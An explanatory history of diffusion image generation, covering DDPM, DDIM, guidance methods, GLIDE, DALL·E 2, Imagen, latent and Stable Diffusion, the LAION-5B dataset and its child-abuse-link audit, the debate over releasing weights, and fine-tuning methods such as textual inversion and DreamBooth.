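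Song and Ermon's model had an FID of 25.32 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, so the shared principle doesn't explain DDPM's score by itself. Ho and colleagues credited several differences, including that DDPM used a U-Net with attention, scaled down the picture's pixel values at each noising step, and derived its sampling step sizes from the noising process, whereas Song and Ermon had set theirs by hand.

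### Steady training and slow sampling

Diffusion models are easier to train than GANs because the program generates the noise itself, so the correct answer is already available. The network solves an ordinary regression problem with a fixed target, whereas in a GAN every update to one network changes the other's target.

Diffusion models are steadier to train, but training can still go wrong. It became unstable when Ho and colleagues also had the network learn how much randomness to use in each sampling step. They also had to lower the learning rate for larger images.

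Unlike a GAN's loss, this loss also penalizes the model for leaving out kinds of pictures that appear in the training data. The network has to estimate the noise added to every training picture, so a network that had learned nothing about flamingos, for example, would estimate the noise in flamingo pictures badly, and its loss would be higher.

Diffusion models generate pictures slowly. Each sampling step depends on the result of the one before, so the steps for a single picture can't be divided among processors. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, estimated that making 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on one gaming card took about 20 hours with DDPM and less than a minute with a GAN. At 256 by 256 pixels, DDPM would take nearly 1,000 hours for the same number of images, or 72 seconds per picture.

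### Skipping steps

Song, Meng and Ermon found a way to skip most of the steps without retraining the network. The training loss depends only on how a noisy image relates to its original, not on the smaller steps between them, so a network trained for one sequence of steps also works for a shorter one.

Their sampler, DDIM, uses the noise estimate to guess the finished picture and then mixes the same estimated noise back in at a lower level:

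new x = √a′ × guess at x_0 + √(1 − a′) × ê

where a′ is the share of signal at the next level. In the example, suppose the network wrongly estimates −0.4 and so guesses 0.63 for the pixel. Jumping from a = 0.25 to a′ = 0.64 gives 0.8 × 0.63 + 0.6 × (−0.4), or about 0.26. With a perfect estimate, the value would have been 0.34. The pixel is a little off, but the network gets another chance to estimate the noise, this time at a level where a mistake does less damage to the guess.

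DDIM produced good samples 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. It adds no new noise during sampling, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. Running it from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps gives pictures that share their main features. Blending two starting noises gives a smooth blend of their two pictures, much as GAN users could move between latent codes.

Using fewer steps still reduced quality somewhat, and DDIM wasn't always the best choice. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), Nichol and Dhariwal at OpenAI trained models with 4,000 steps, and using all of them took several minutes per picture. A more stable method of learning the amount of randomness in each step let them get close to the best FID with only 100 steps. DDIM did better than their sampler with fewer than 50 steps and worse with 50 or more.

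### Beating GANs on ImageNet

In early 2021, GANs still had the best scores on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, suspected this was because researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and because GANs could trade variety for better individual pictures, as BigGAN did with its truncation trick. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

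In "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis", Dhariwal and Nichol tested a series of changes to the network on images of 128 by 128 pixels. They added more attention heads, which let each position in the image draw on others in several ways at once, and applied attention at three scales instead of one. They also borrowed BigGAN's blocks for shrinking and enlarging. Finally, they supplied the category and the noise level by scaling and shifting the values in each block, much as StyleGAN applied its styles. In a direct test, that last change alone lowered the FID from 15.08 to 13.06.

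The second advantage was harder to copy. Reducing the random noise during sampling, the obvious equivalent of truncation, only made the pictures smooth and blurry. Dhariwal and Nichol instead used a second network, a classifier, to push each step towards the requested category. The method, known as classifier guidance, starts from Bayes' rule. The score of an image given a category y splits into two parts:

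slope of log p(x | y) = slope of log p(x) + slope of log p(y | x)

The diffusion model supplies the first part. The classifier, trained to recognise categories in noisy images, supplies the second through its gradients, as CLIP did for VQGAN. The program multiplies the second part by a scale s and adds the result to the first.

In theory s should be 1. In practice, when they guided a model trained without labels, s = 1 produced images that the classifier gave about a 50% chance of belonging to the right category, but that didn't look like that category to people. Increasing s to 10 brought the classifier's confidence close to 100% and turned unconvincing pictures into recognisable corgis. A scale of s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image a 90% chance of showing a corgi and another 60%, the first counts 1.5 times as much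 as the second at s = 1 and about 58 times as much at s = 10.

With both changes, diffusion overtook BigGAN-deep, an improved BigGAN, at every size. These are Dhariwal and Nichol's FIDs on ImageNet. Their models used 250 sampling steps except in the last column:

| Image size in pixels | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion, no guidance | Diffusion, guided | Diffusion, guided, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
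| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | 5.98 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 5.44 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 8.41 |

Guidance let the improved network beat the GAN on larger images. Without it, the network lost clearly on those and only just won on the smallest ones. Adding a second diffusion model to enlarge a smaller picture lowered the best scores further, to 3.94 at 256 pixels and 3.85 at 512.

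Dhariwal and Nichol also measured quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones. At 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, while guided diffusion had 0.82 and 0.52. By this measure, the GAN's individual pictures were at least as realistic, and diffusion's advantage was that it covered more of the data. The diffusion samples included single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads and a tench (a kind of fish) without an angler holding it, none of which appeared in the BigGAN samples used for comparison.

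Diffusion models could outperform BigGAN-deep without using more computation, although the best ones used a lot. The guided model at 256 pixels took 962 V100-days to train (a V100-day is one V100 GPU running for a day), compared with an estimated 128 to 256 for BigGAN-deep. But a two-stage version that trained for only 126 V100-days scored 4.93, still well ahead of the GAN. The BigGAN-deep estimate is rough because the model's developers gave only approximate figures for a different kind of chip.

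### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance required a second network, an image classifier trained specifically to work on noisy images. Users could choose only from the classifier's fixed list of categories. As with the GANs whose discriminators contained an ImageNet classifier, guidance might also have been improving the FID by fooling the similar network used to calculate it.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. While training a diffusion model on labelled images, they replaced the label with a blank some of the time, so the same network learned to estimate the noise with and without a label. Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, but blanking half was worse.

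At each sampling step, the program runs the network twice. One pass gives e_c, the noise estimate with the label, and the other gives e_u, the estimate without it. The program then uses

ê = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

The difference e_c − e_u is the change the label makes to the estimate, and w scales that change. With w = 0 the label has no effect, w = 1 gives the model's ordinary estimate with the label, and a larger w exaggerates the label's influence.

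Suppose that for the same pixel, with x_t = −0.033 and a = 0.25, the network estimates the noise as −0.3 without a label and −0.5 with one. These estimates imply finished values of 0.45 and 0.8, so the label makes the pixel brighter. With w = 3, the combined estimate is −0.3 + 3 × (−0.2) = −0.9, which implies a value of 1.49, above the maximum of 1. Overshoots like this probably help explain why Ho and Salimans' strongly guided pictures had garish, saturated colours.

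They measured the trade on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps. The Inception Score, which should be high, rewards pictures that a classifier can confidently assign to one category, and it takes no account of variety within a category:

| w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

(Ho and Salimans' own w is smaller by 1, because they wrote the formula differently.)

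A little guidance improved both scores. With more, the pictures became easier to recognise but more alike, and the FID worsened because it also measures variety. Dhariwal and Nichol had seen the same pattern with their classifier. At 256 pixels, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 lifted precision from 0.82 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.52 to 0.32. Strong guidance is therefore better suited to making one good picture of a malamute than a hundred different ones. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm in products where some groups are already underrepresented in the data.

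Their score of 2.43 was better than the 2.97 of classifier guidance, and they reached it without using a classifier's gradients. This answers much of the doubt about whether good scores come from fooling a network, though both scores still depend on a network of that kind. The comparison also favors the new method, which needs two passes through its network at each step. With half as many steps, and so about the same number of passes as Dhariwal and Nichol's model, it scored 3.04, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

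For text-to-image generation, removing the fixed list of categories mattered more than a small difference in FID. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains that the label can be a whole caption, and the blank can be an empty caption. The same formula then pushes the picture towards any sentence a user types. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it.

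### Better pictures for the same people

Until late 2021, the people making pictures with diffusion models were mainly researchers. The code for the 2015 model, for DDPM and for Dhariwal and Nichol's models was public, but training took a lot of computation. Training even the small CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours on hardware comparable to eight V100 GPUs. Of the models that beat BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels, the one that needed the least computation would have taken more than two weeks on eight such GPUs.

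Outsiders also had little control over what these models generated. DDPM produced random faces, churches, bedrooms and cats. Dhariwal and Nichol's best models accepted one of 1,000 category names, as BigGAN had in 2018, but took far longer to generate each picture. Dhariwal and Nichol suggested steering diffusion with a version of CLIP trained on noisy images, and at the end of 2021 GLIDE used diffusion to generate pictures from captions. But OpenAI released only the reduced version of GLIDE, so hobbyists who wanted a picture from a sentence still had reason to use VQGAN-CLIP.

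Much of the computation came from working on pixels directly. Each of the 250 or 1,000 passes had to process the whole image, including detail that nobody can see. Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, runs the same loop on a much smaller compressed representation of the image, produced by an autoencoder.

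## The text-to-image systems of 2022: closed services and public weights

By late 2021, diffusion models could make better pictures than GANs, and DALL·E could generate one from a caption. Over the next six months OpenAI and Google combined the two in GLIDE (December 2021), DALL·E 2 (April 2022) and Imagen (May 2022). All three make a small picture by diffusion and then enlarge it, and they differ mainly in how they turn the prompt into numbers. Neither company released the weights of its full models. In August 2022 a group of researchers in Germany and a start-up in London published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could run on a gaming computer.

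### GLIDE

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, took the network that had beaten BigGAN and replaced its category label with a caption. A transformer with 1.2 billion weights converts the caption into one vector per token. The diffusion network uses the last vector as a summary of the whole caption, and its attention layers can use all of them, so one part of the picture can depend on particular words. This network makes a 64-by-64-pixel image, which a second diffusion model enlarges to 256 by 256.

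Nichol's team compared two ways of guiding the picture towards the caption. One used a version of CLIP trained on noisy images and adjusted the picture to raise CLIP's matching score, and the other was classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance did much better on CLIP's own score, but human ratings favoured classifier-free guidance. The ratings imply that people would find the classifier-free picture more realistic in about 71% of comparisons and a better match to the caption in about 62%. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was finding pictures that CLIP wrongly scored as good matches.

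People also preferred GLIDE's pictures to those of the first DALL·E, judging them more realistic 87% of the time and a better match for the prompt 69% of the time, even though CLIP had picked each DALL·E picture from many candidates. Some of this lead came from sharpness, since the figures fell to 66% and 61% when the team passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL·E's blurry autoencoder. The two models took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

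GLIDE could also edit pictures. The team erased random regions of training images and trained the model to fill them in. A user could generate a picture of a living room, erase part of the wall and ask for a painting of a corgi there, then add a coffee table and a vase in the same way. The new objects matched the lighting and style around them. GLIDE took 15 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. It failed on some very unusual requests, such as a cat with eight legs.

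### DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 adds a stage between the caption and the picture. CLIP turns an image into a vector, its embedding, which records the subject and style but not every detail. Many different pictures therefore have nearly the same embedding. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the task in two:

p(x | y) = p(z | y) × p(x | z, y)

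Here y is the caption, x the picture and z the picture's CLIP embedding. The equation is exact because a picture has only one embedding. A network called the prior handles the first factor by predicting an embedding from the caption. A decoder handles the second by drawing a picture with that embedding. Shirvani explains that OpenAI's team called the method unCLIP because it does the reverse of CLIP.

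To make a picture, the version in the paper goes through four stages:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. The prior, a transformer with a billion weights, starts from a random vector and removes noise in 64 steps until it has an image embedding. It does this twice, and the program keeps the result more similar to the text embedding.
3. The decoder, a modified GLIDE, makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in 250 steps.
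4. Two more diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 pixels in 27 steps and to 1,024 by 1,024 in 15.

CLIP trains matching captions and images to have similar embeddings, so Ramesh and colleagues used small models to test whether the prior was necessary. Feeding text embeddings to a decoder trained on image embeddings gave an FID of 16.55, compared with 9.16 for a decoder trained on text embeddings and 7.99 for the full method. People found the full method's pictures more realistic than those of the text-embedding decoder in 57% of comparisons, so the prior helped slightly.

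DALL·E 2's main gain over GLIDE was variety. People judged its sets of pictures more varied 70.5% of the time. It roughly tied on realism (48.9%) and did slightly worse at matching the caption (45.3%). Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures more alike. Its pictures of a vase of red roses, for example, converged on similar camera angles, colours and sizes. In DALL·E 2, the prior sets the content before the guided decoder starts, so stronger guidance improves the lighting and shadows without changing the scene.

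Embeddings also made new kinds of editing possible. A user could supply a picture and get variations on it, or blend two pictures by moving between their embeddings. Subtracting the text embedding of "a photo of a landscape in winter" from that of the same landscape in autumn gave a direction for making a winter photograph look autumnal. Radford's team had used similar arithmetic on GAN codes in 2015 to add spectacles to faces, but they had to find example pictures for each feature, while CLIP users needed only a phrase.

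The embedding was also a source of errors. DALL·E 2 was worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube, probably because a CLIP embedding records which colours and objects are present without firmly linking each colour to its object. DALL·E 2 also misspelled words. When Ramesh and colleagues asked for a sign that says "deep learning", the letters came out jumbled.

### Imagen

Google's Imagen, described by Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, uses T5-XXL to turn the prompt into vectors and has no stage for predicting an embedding. T5-XXL is a language model with 4.6 billion weights, trained only on text. The researchers froze it, leaving its weights unchanged while they trained the rest of the system, so they could compute the vectors for every training caption once, in advance.

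A language model trained only on text can learn from far more writing than one trained on captioned images, and much of that writing is more complex than a caption. Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the diffusion network did. On ordinary COCO captions, the text-only T5-XXL and CLIP's text encoder gave similar results. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that the team wrote or collected, people preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories, which included counting, colours and spatial relations.

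Imagen's first diffusion model has 2 billion weights and makes a 64-by-64-pixel picture. Two smaller models, with 600 million and 400 million weights, enlarge it to 256 by 256 and then 1,024 by 1,024. An enlarging network trained on clean small pictures can make errors when given another network's slightly flawed output. The team therefore added noise to the small pictures during training and gave the network the noise level as an input.

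Strong guidance can push pixel values outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. Cutting off the excess turns both 1.2 and 1.5 into 1, which leaves flat, oversaturated areas. Imagen's solution, dynamic thresholding, chooses a limit s at each step so that a set percentage of the pixel values lie between −s and s. If s is more than 1, the program cuts off values outside that range and divides the rest by s. With s = 1.5, the values 1.2 and 1.5 become 0.8 and 1, so they stay distinct. This let Imagen use much stronger guidance without spoiling the colours.

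On COCO, Imagen had an FID of 7.27, compared with 10.39 for DALL·E 2 and 12.24 for GLIDE. People comparing an Imagen picture with a real photograph chose the Imagen picture as more realistic 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% for captions without people, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. People also preferred Imagen to DALL·E 2 on DrawBench, although Imagen's developers had designed that test.

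### Who could use them

OpenAI released the weights for only a small version of GLIDE, with 300 million parameters instead of the 3.5 billion in the full model's main network. The team had removed pictures of people from the small version's training data, along with many violent images and hate symbols. Nichol and colleagues argued that releasing the full model without safeguards would make it much easier to produce convincing disinformation and deepfakes. In their tests, the small version never drew a recognisable human, but other problems remained. For example, it drew more pink toys when asked for "toys for girls" than when asked for toys for boys.

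Google released neither code nor a demonstration of Imagen. Saharia and colleagues cited the risk of misuse and concerns about the training data. They had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions from the web in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Their early tests found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. They promised to look for a form of release that allowed outside auditing without unrestricted access.

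OpenAI offered DALL·E 2 as a hosted service with a waiting list. It filtered explicit sexual and violent images out of the training data and blocked prompts that broke its rules, including requests for public figures. At first it also refused uploaded photographs with realistic faces. By mid-May 2022, users had made 3 million images. On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list and introduced paid credits. Users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four images, so images made with bought credits cost about 3.3 cents each. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 28 September, when it reported more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day.

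Midjourney, a small self-funded company in San Francisco led by David Holz, opened its service to everyone on 12 July 2022. Users joined its server on the chat platform Discord and typed "/imagine" followed by a prompt, and a bot replied with four pictures. After a free trial, a subscription cost $10 a month for about 200 images or $30 for unlimited use. Holz said in August that the company was already profitable. Most people worked in public channels, where beginners could read and copy the prompts behind other people's pictures. Midjourney banned certain words from prompts. It published neither a paper nor weights, so outsiders knew little about how the model worked.

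Later that month, a Midjourney picture won first place for digital art at the Colorado State Fair. Jason Allen had entered *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a scene of figures in robes before a huge round window, under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The two judges didn't know that Midjourney was an image generator, but said afterwards that they would have given it the prize anyway. Other artists were angry, though Allen had followed the rules. He later told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions before editing the result in other software. The prize went to one selected and edited picture in a small competition, so it is weak evidence of the quality of Midjourney's typical output.

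### Latent diffusion

GLIDE, DALL·E 2 and Imagen all run diffusion on pixels, and reduce the computation needed by starting with a small picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues at universities in Munich and Heidelberg instead compressed each picture with an autoencoder and ran diffusion on the compressed code.

In latent diffusion, an autoencoder handles fine texture, and a diffusion model determines what the picture shows and how its parts fit together. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels has to do both.

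The autoencoder shrinks the width and height by a factor f and stores a few numbers for each position in the resulting grid. Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, uses f = 8 and four numbers per position:

- the picture has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers
- its code has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers

The code is 48 times smaller than the image. Unlike the short codes of early VAEs, it keeps the layout of a picture, with each position describing roughly one patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

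Rombach's team trained this autoencoder with VQGAN's perceptual loss and discriminator, which keep the rebuilt pictures sharp. One version also has a VAE's KL term, but with a weight of only about a millionth. A VAE needs a much larger weight because it draws its codes directly from a bell curve. In this system a diffusion model produces the codes, so the autoencoder's training can focus on rebuilding pictures accurately.

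The diffusion model trains as before, with the code z in place of the pixels:

loss = average of ‖e − ê(z_t, t, y)‖²

where z_t is the noisy code and y is the prompt. To make a picture, the program starts with a grid of random numbers, removes noise step by step and runs the decoder once at the end. The expensive network, which runs at every step, never handles a full-size picture.

Moderate compression, with f from 4 to 16, worked best when the team trained models with f from 1 (raw pixels) to 32, each with the same computing budget. Training was slow at f = 1 or 2, and at f = 32 the autoencoder discarded so much information that the pictures soon stopped improving. After 2 million training steps on ImageNet, the model with f = 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel model. Transformers that predict image tokens usually need stronger compression, because attention over long sequences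 requires so much computation. The U-Net in latent diffusion consists mostly of convolutional layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of positions, so it can use a larger code that preserves more of the image.

The savings are smaller than the reduction in numbers suggests. Rombach and colleagues compared two models of equal size on inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a picture:

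| | Pixels | Latent code, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per second | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Generated images per second, 256 × 256 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Generated images per second, 512 × 512 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Hours per pass through the data | 20.7 | 7.7 |
| FID after six passes | 24.74 | 15.21 |

With f = 4, the grid has one-sixteenth as many positions, but training ran only about three times as fast and generation four to five times as fast. The latent model still produced better pictures with much less computation.

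The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token. In several layers of the U-Net, the program computes a query for each position in the picture's grid, and a key and a value for each token:

Q = W_Q × picture features, K = W_K × text vectors, V = W_V × text vectors

The W's are matrices of learned weights. The layer then applies the usual attention formula, but takes the queries from the picture and the keys and values from the text.

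Suppose the prompt contains only "dog" and "tree", and a position near the top of the grid has a score of 2 for "tree" and 0 for "dog". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the position receives mostly information about the tree. A position lower down may have the opposite scores. The layer only needs a list of vectors, so the same design works with other inputs, such as labelled boxes showing where each object should go.

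Latent diffusion with guidance scored an FID of 3.60 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels with 400 million weights, compared with 4.59 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model with 608 million. A text-to-image version with 1.45 billion weights, trained on LAION-400M, scored 12.63 on COCO, almost as good as GLIDE, which had more than three times as many weights. Rombach and colleagues acknowledged that the method was still slower than a GAN and that the autoencoder lost some fine detail. They published the code and the trained weights.

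### Stable Diffusion

Patrick Esser, by then at the video-software company Runway, and Robin Rombach, at LMU Munich, led work on a larger text-to-image model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, they had help from the open research group EleutherAI; LAION, a German non-profit that collected the training data; and Stability AI's own team, whose lead generative AI developer was Katherine Crowson.

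Stability AI, a London start-up run by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, supplied the computing power. The law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes an agreement under which the company gave the developers access to machines at Amazon Web Services. Stability AI had a cluster of more than 4,000 A100 GPUs there, and Business Insider reported that the company spent more than $50 million on operations and cloud computing.

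Stable Diffusion replaced the text encoder of Rombach's 2021 model, which had been trained from scratch, with a frozen CLIP text encoder. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, published by Rombach and Esser's research group, CompVis, credits the Imagen paper with the idea of a fixed, pretrained encoder. Google had withheld Imagen, but by publishing the method it helped others build an open rival.

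The team trained the model first on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, then 512 by 512, and finally on a subset that another program predicted people would find attractive. The first public version, 1.4, went through about 1.17 million training steps of 2,048 images each, or 2.4 billion images counting repeats. In the last stage, the team blanked 10% of the captions to improve guidance.

CompVis puts the total for training Stable Diffusion at 150,000 A100-hours on 256 GPUs, or about 24 days of continuous use. Mostaque valued this at about $600,000 at market prices, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives about $300,000, also citing Mostaque. The two figures work out to $4 and $2 per GPU-hour, so the lower one may reflect a discount. Neither includes salaries, failed experiments or the cost of collecting the data.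 Mostaque guessed that DALL·E 2 had needed about a million A100-hours, but he was a competitor without access to OpenAI's records.

Stable Diffusion was first available to more than 10,000 testers on Discord, who made 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. According to ActuIA, Stability AI announced on 10 August 2022 that about 1,000 researchers would get the weights. The weights leaked before their public release on 22 August.

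CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-4-original* lists the main file for version 1.4 at 4.27 gigabytes. The U-Net has about 860 million weights, the text encoder 123 million and the autoencoder roughly 84 million. At four bytes each, these weights account for the whole file. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* puts the graphics memory needed at 6.9 gigabytes, so an ordinary gaming card with 8 gigabytes was enough. Users with less could store each weight in two bytes instead of four, and programmers soon got an optimised version to run in 2.4 gigabytes. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels took a few seconds to generate and, once the user had downloaded the file, cost only the electricity.

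The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses, such as exploiting children or spreading false information to hurt others. Anyone who shares the model or builds a service with it must pass on these conditions. Rombach and Esser were more cautious in the model card, describing the model as intended for research only and unfit for products without further safety measures. Stability AI was already selling access to the model through its DreamStudio website.

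The software included a safety filter that checked each finished picture and withheld those it classified as sexual. Stability AI pointed out that users could readily adjust the filter's settings. They could also switch it off by changing a line or two of code. The filter therefore helped people avoid seeing sexual pictures by accident, but couldn't stop anyone who wanted to see them.

### LAION-5B

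Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset LAION released in March 2022. It contains 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and the web address of an image rather than the image itself. About 2.3 billion of the captions are in English. DALL·E 2's image-generating networks were trained on about 250 million images, and Imagen on about 860 million image-caption pairs.

LAION's programs went through the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web, and collected images with the descriptions website owners had written for them. CLIP then compared each picture with its description, and the programs discarded pairs whose similarity fell below a threshold, which was 0.28 for English. This removed about 90% of more than 50 billion candidates. Nobody checked the remaining pairs by hand. LAION added automatic estimates of whether each picture was unsafe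 or had a watermark, and let users decide what to exclude.

Because the dataset was public, outsiders could examine it. An analysis of 12 million entries in August 2022 found that about 47% came from only 100 websites, including blogs, shops and the art site DeviantArt. People could search for their own pictures, and some artists later sued. CompVis acknowledged that nobody had removed duplicates and that Stable Diffusion had partly memorised some pictures that appeared many times. It also warned that the model often treated white and Western cultures as the default, and worked much worse with prompts in languages other than English.

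In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. It is illegal to view or keep such images, so Thiel picked out suspicious entries with LAION's own safety estimates and then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, to compare their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. This was probably an undercount, since many links had stopped working and fingerprint matching mainly catches images that the authorities already know about.

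The suspected entries made up less than one in a million of the dataset, and Thiel didn't claim that they alone explained why Stable Diffusion could produce abuse images. A model that has learned from pictures of children and from adult pornography can combine the two. But some of the victims' pictures appeared repeatedly, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. Anyone who had downloaded the pictures for the full dataset also probably possessed illegal material. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 if they lacked safeguards.

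LAION said it had a zero-tolerance policy for illegal content and took its datasets offline while it checked them. Stability AI said it had trained its models on a filtered part of the data. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. Neither the takedown nor the new release could change the copies of the dataset and the models that people had already downloaded.

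### The argument over open release

Stability AI justified publishing the weights largely as a way to widen access. It wanted "billions of people" to be able to make art. It also described image generation as a cooperative field and said its own model depended on published work by OpenAI, Google and others. Rombach and colleagues had made a related argument in 2021, that if only a few laboratories could afford to train and run diffusion models, only those laboratories could study them.

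For programmers, downloading the model also had practical advantages over using a website. A week after the release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL·E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". A developer could build a product on the model without asking permission or paying for each image, and no company could later withdraw it.

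Mostaque argued that people were responsible for using the technology legally and ethically, and that companies which restricted it were being paternalistic. Most users did want harmless pictures, but leaving responsibility to them does little for someone shown in a fake pornographic image, who never agreed to the licence and may be unable to find out who broke it. Rombach and colleagues had warned that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce and that deepfakes disproportionately harmed women.

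Before the public release, critics objected that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters DALL·E 2 used to block public figures and the most offensive content. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on the controversy on 18 August. In September, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office. Her letter described users making violent pictures of Asian women and pornography of real people, and asked the government to consider restrictions, including export controls. OpenAI could respond to such uses of DALL·E 2 by changing a filter or closing an account, but Stability AI could do so only on its own website.

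Defenders could reply that withholding one model achieves little if similar ones are already public. Nichol and colleagues had found some evidence for this with the small GLIDE model. When they connected it to a public CLIP-guided program, the combination could make some hateful images, but their quality was roughly the same as when the program used another public model. The argument was weaker for Stable Diffusion, which was far better than anything else people could download in August 2022, so its release added much more to what a malicious user could do.

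The case for outside scrutiny was stronger. Saharia and colleagues had based part of their decision to withhold Imagen on an audit of LAION-400M, which researchers could carry out only because the dataset was public. Thiel's discovery also depended on open data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could run the same checks on the companies' private collections, so the lack of similar findings is not evidence that those collections were clean. These cases support opening datasets to auditors more than giving everyone the weights. Google's proposal to allow audits without unrestricted access would have met much of the need, but in 2022 Google had not put it into practice for Imagen.

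## Adapting a model at home: DreamBooth, LoRA and ControlNet

The public release of Stable Diffusion let people change the model as well as run it. A prompt can only call up what a model has already learned to connect with words, which is little help to someone who wants a picture of their own dog. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) gave Imagen a detailed description of a particular yellow alarm clock and DALL·E 2 a photograph of it, and neither model reproduced the clock's distinctive features accurately. People who have a model's weights can instead train it on a few photographs of the clock, or add a new kind of input, such as a sketch.

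### One new word

The smallest change is to teach the model a new word. A text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each token in the prompt. Textual inversion, introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), adds one vector to the lookup table for an invented word, S\*, and leaves all the model's weights unchanged.

Training starts from the vector for an ordinary word, such as "cat", and uses three to five pictures of the subject. The loss is the usual one for latent diffusion, with prompts such as "A photo of S\*", but training adjusts only the new vector, v:

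v\* = the v that minimises the average of ‖e − ê(z_t, t, y(v))‖²

Here y(v) is the prompt with v in place of S\*. Afterwards, the word can be used in any sentence, such as "an oil painting of S\*".

Gal's team trained for 5,000 steps on two V100 GPUs. For comparison, they asked people to describe each object in up to 30 words so that an artist could recreate it. Pictures made with the learned word kept details that the descriptions missed, such as the colours on a teapot. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, a word vector has 768 numbers, so a learned word takes up about 3 kilobytes. But a new word doesn't expand what the model can draw, so the model may be unable to reproduce a very unusual object.

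### DreamBooth

DreamBooth, developed at Google, changes the model itself, using only three to five photographs. Each has a caption such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with almost no meaning for the model. Ordinary words such as "special" worked less well because the model first had to unlearn their usual meaning. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has learned about dogs, so it can draw this particular dog running or asleep even if every photograph shows it sitting.

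Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likenesses by fine-tuning all the layers, but this caused two problems. The model gradually forgot how to draw other dogs, and it tended to repeat the poses in the photographs. Their remedy was to have the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and to include these in the training:

loss = error on the user's photographs, captioned "a [V] dog" + λ × error on the generated pictures, captioned "a dog"

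With λ = 1, both kinds of picture count equally. The second term penalises the model for departing from how it depicted dogs before fine-tuning. About 1,000 training steps were enough and took five minutes on an A100.

In a user study on 30 objects and pets, participants judged DreamBooth's pictures closer to the subject in 68% of comparisons and textual inversion's closer in 22%, and were undecided in the rest. They judged DreamBooth's pictures better at following the prompt in 81% of comparisons and textual inversion's better in 12%. The same training works on faces. In late 2022 the phone app Lensa offered this to users, who uploaded selfies and received a set of stylised portraits.

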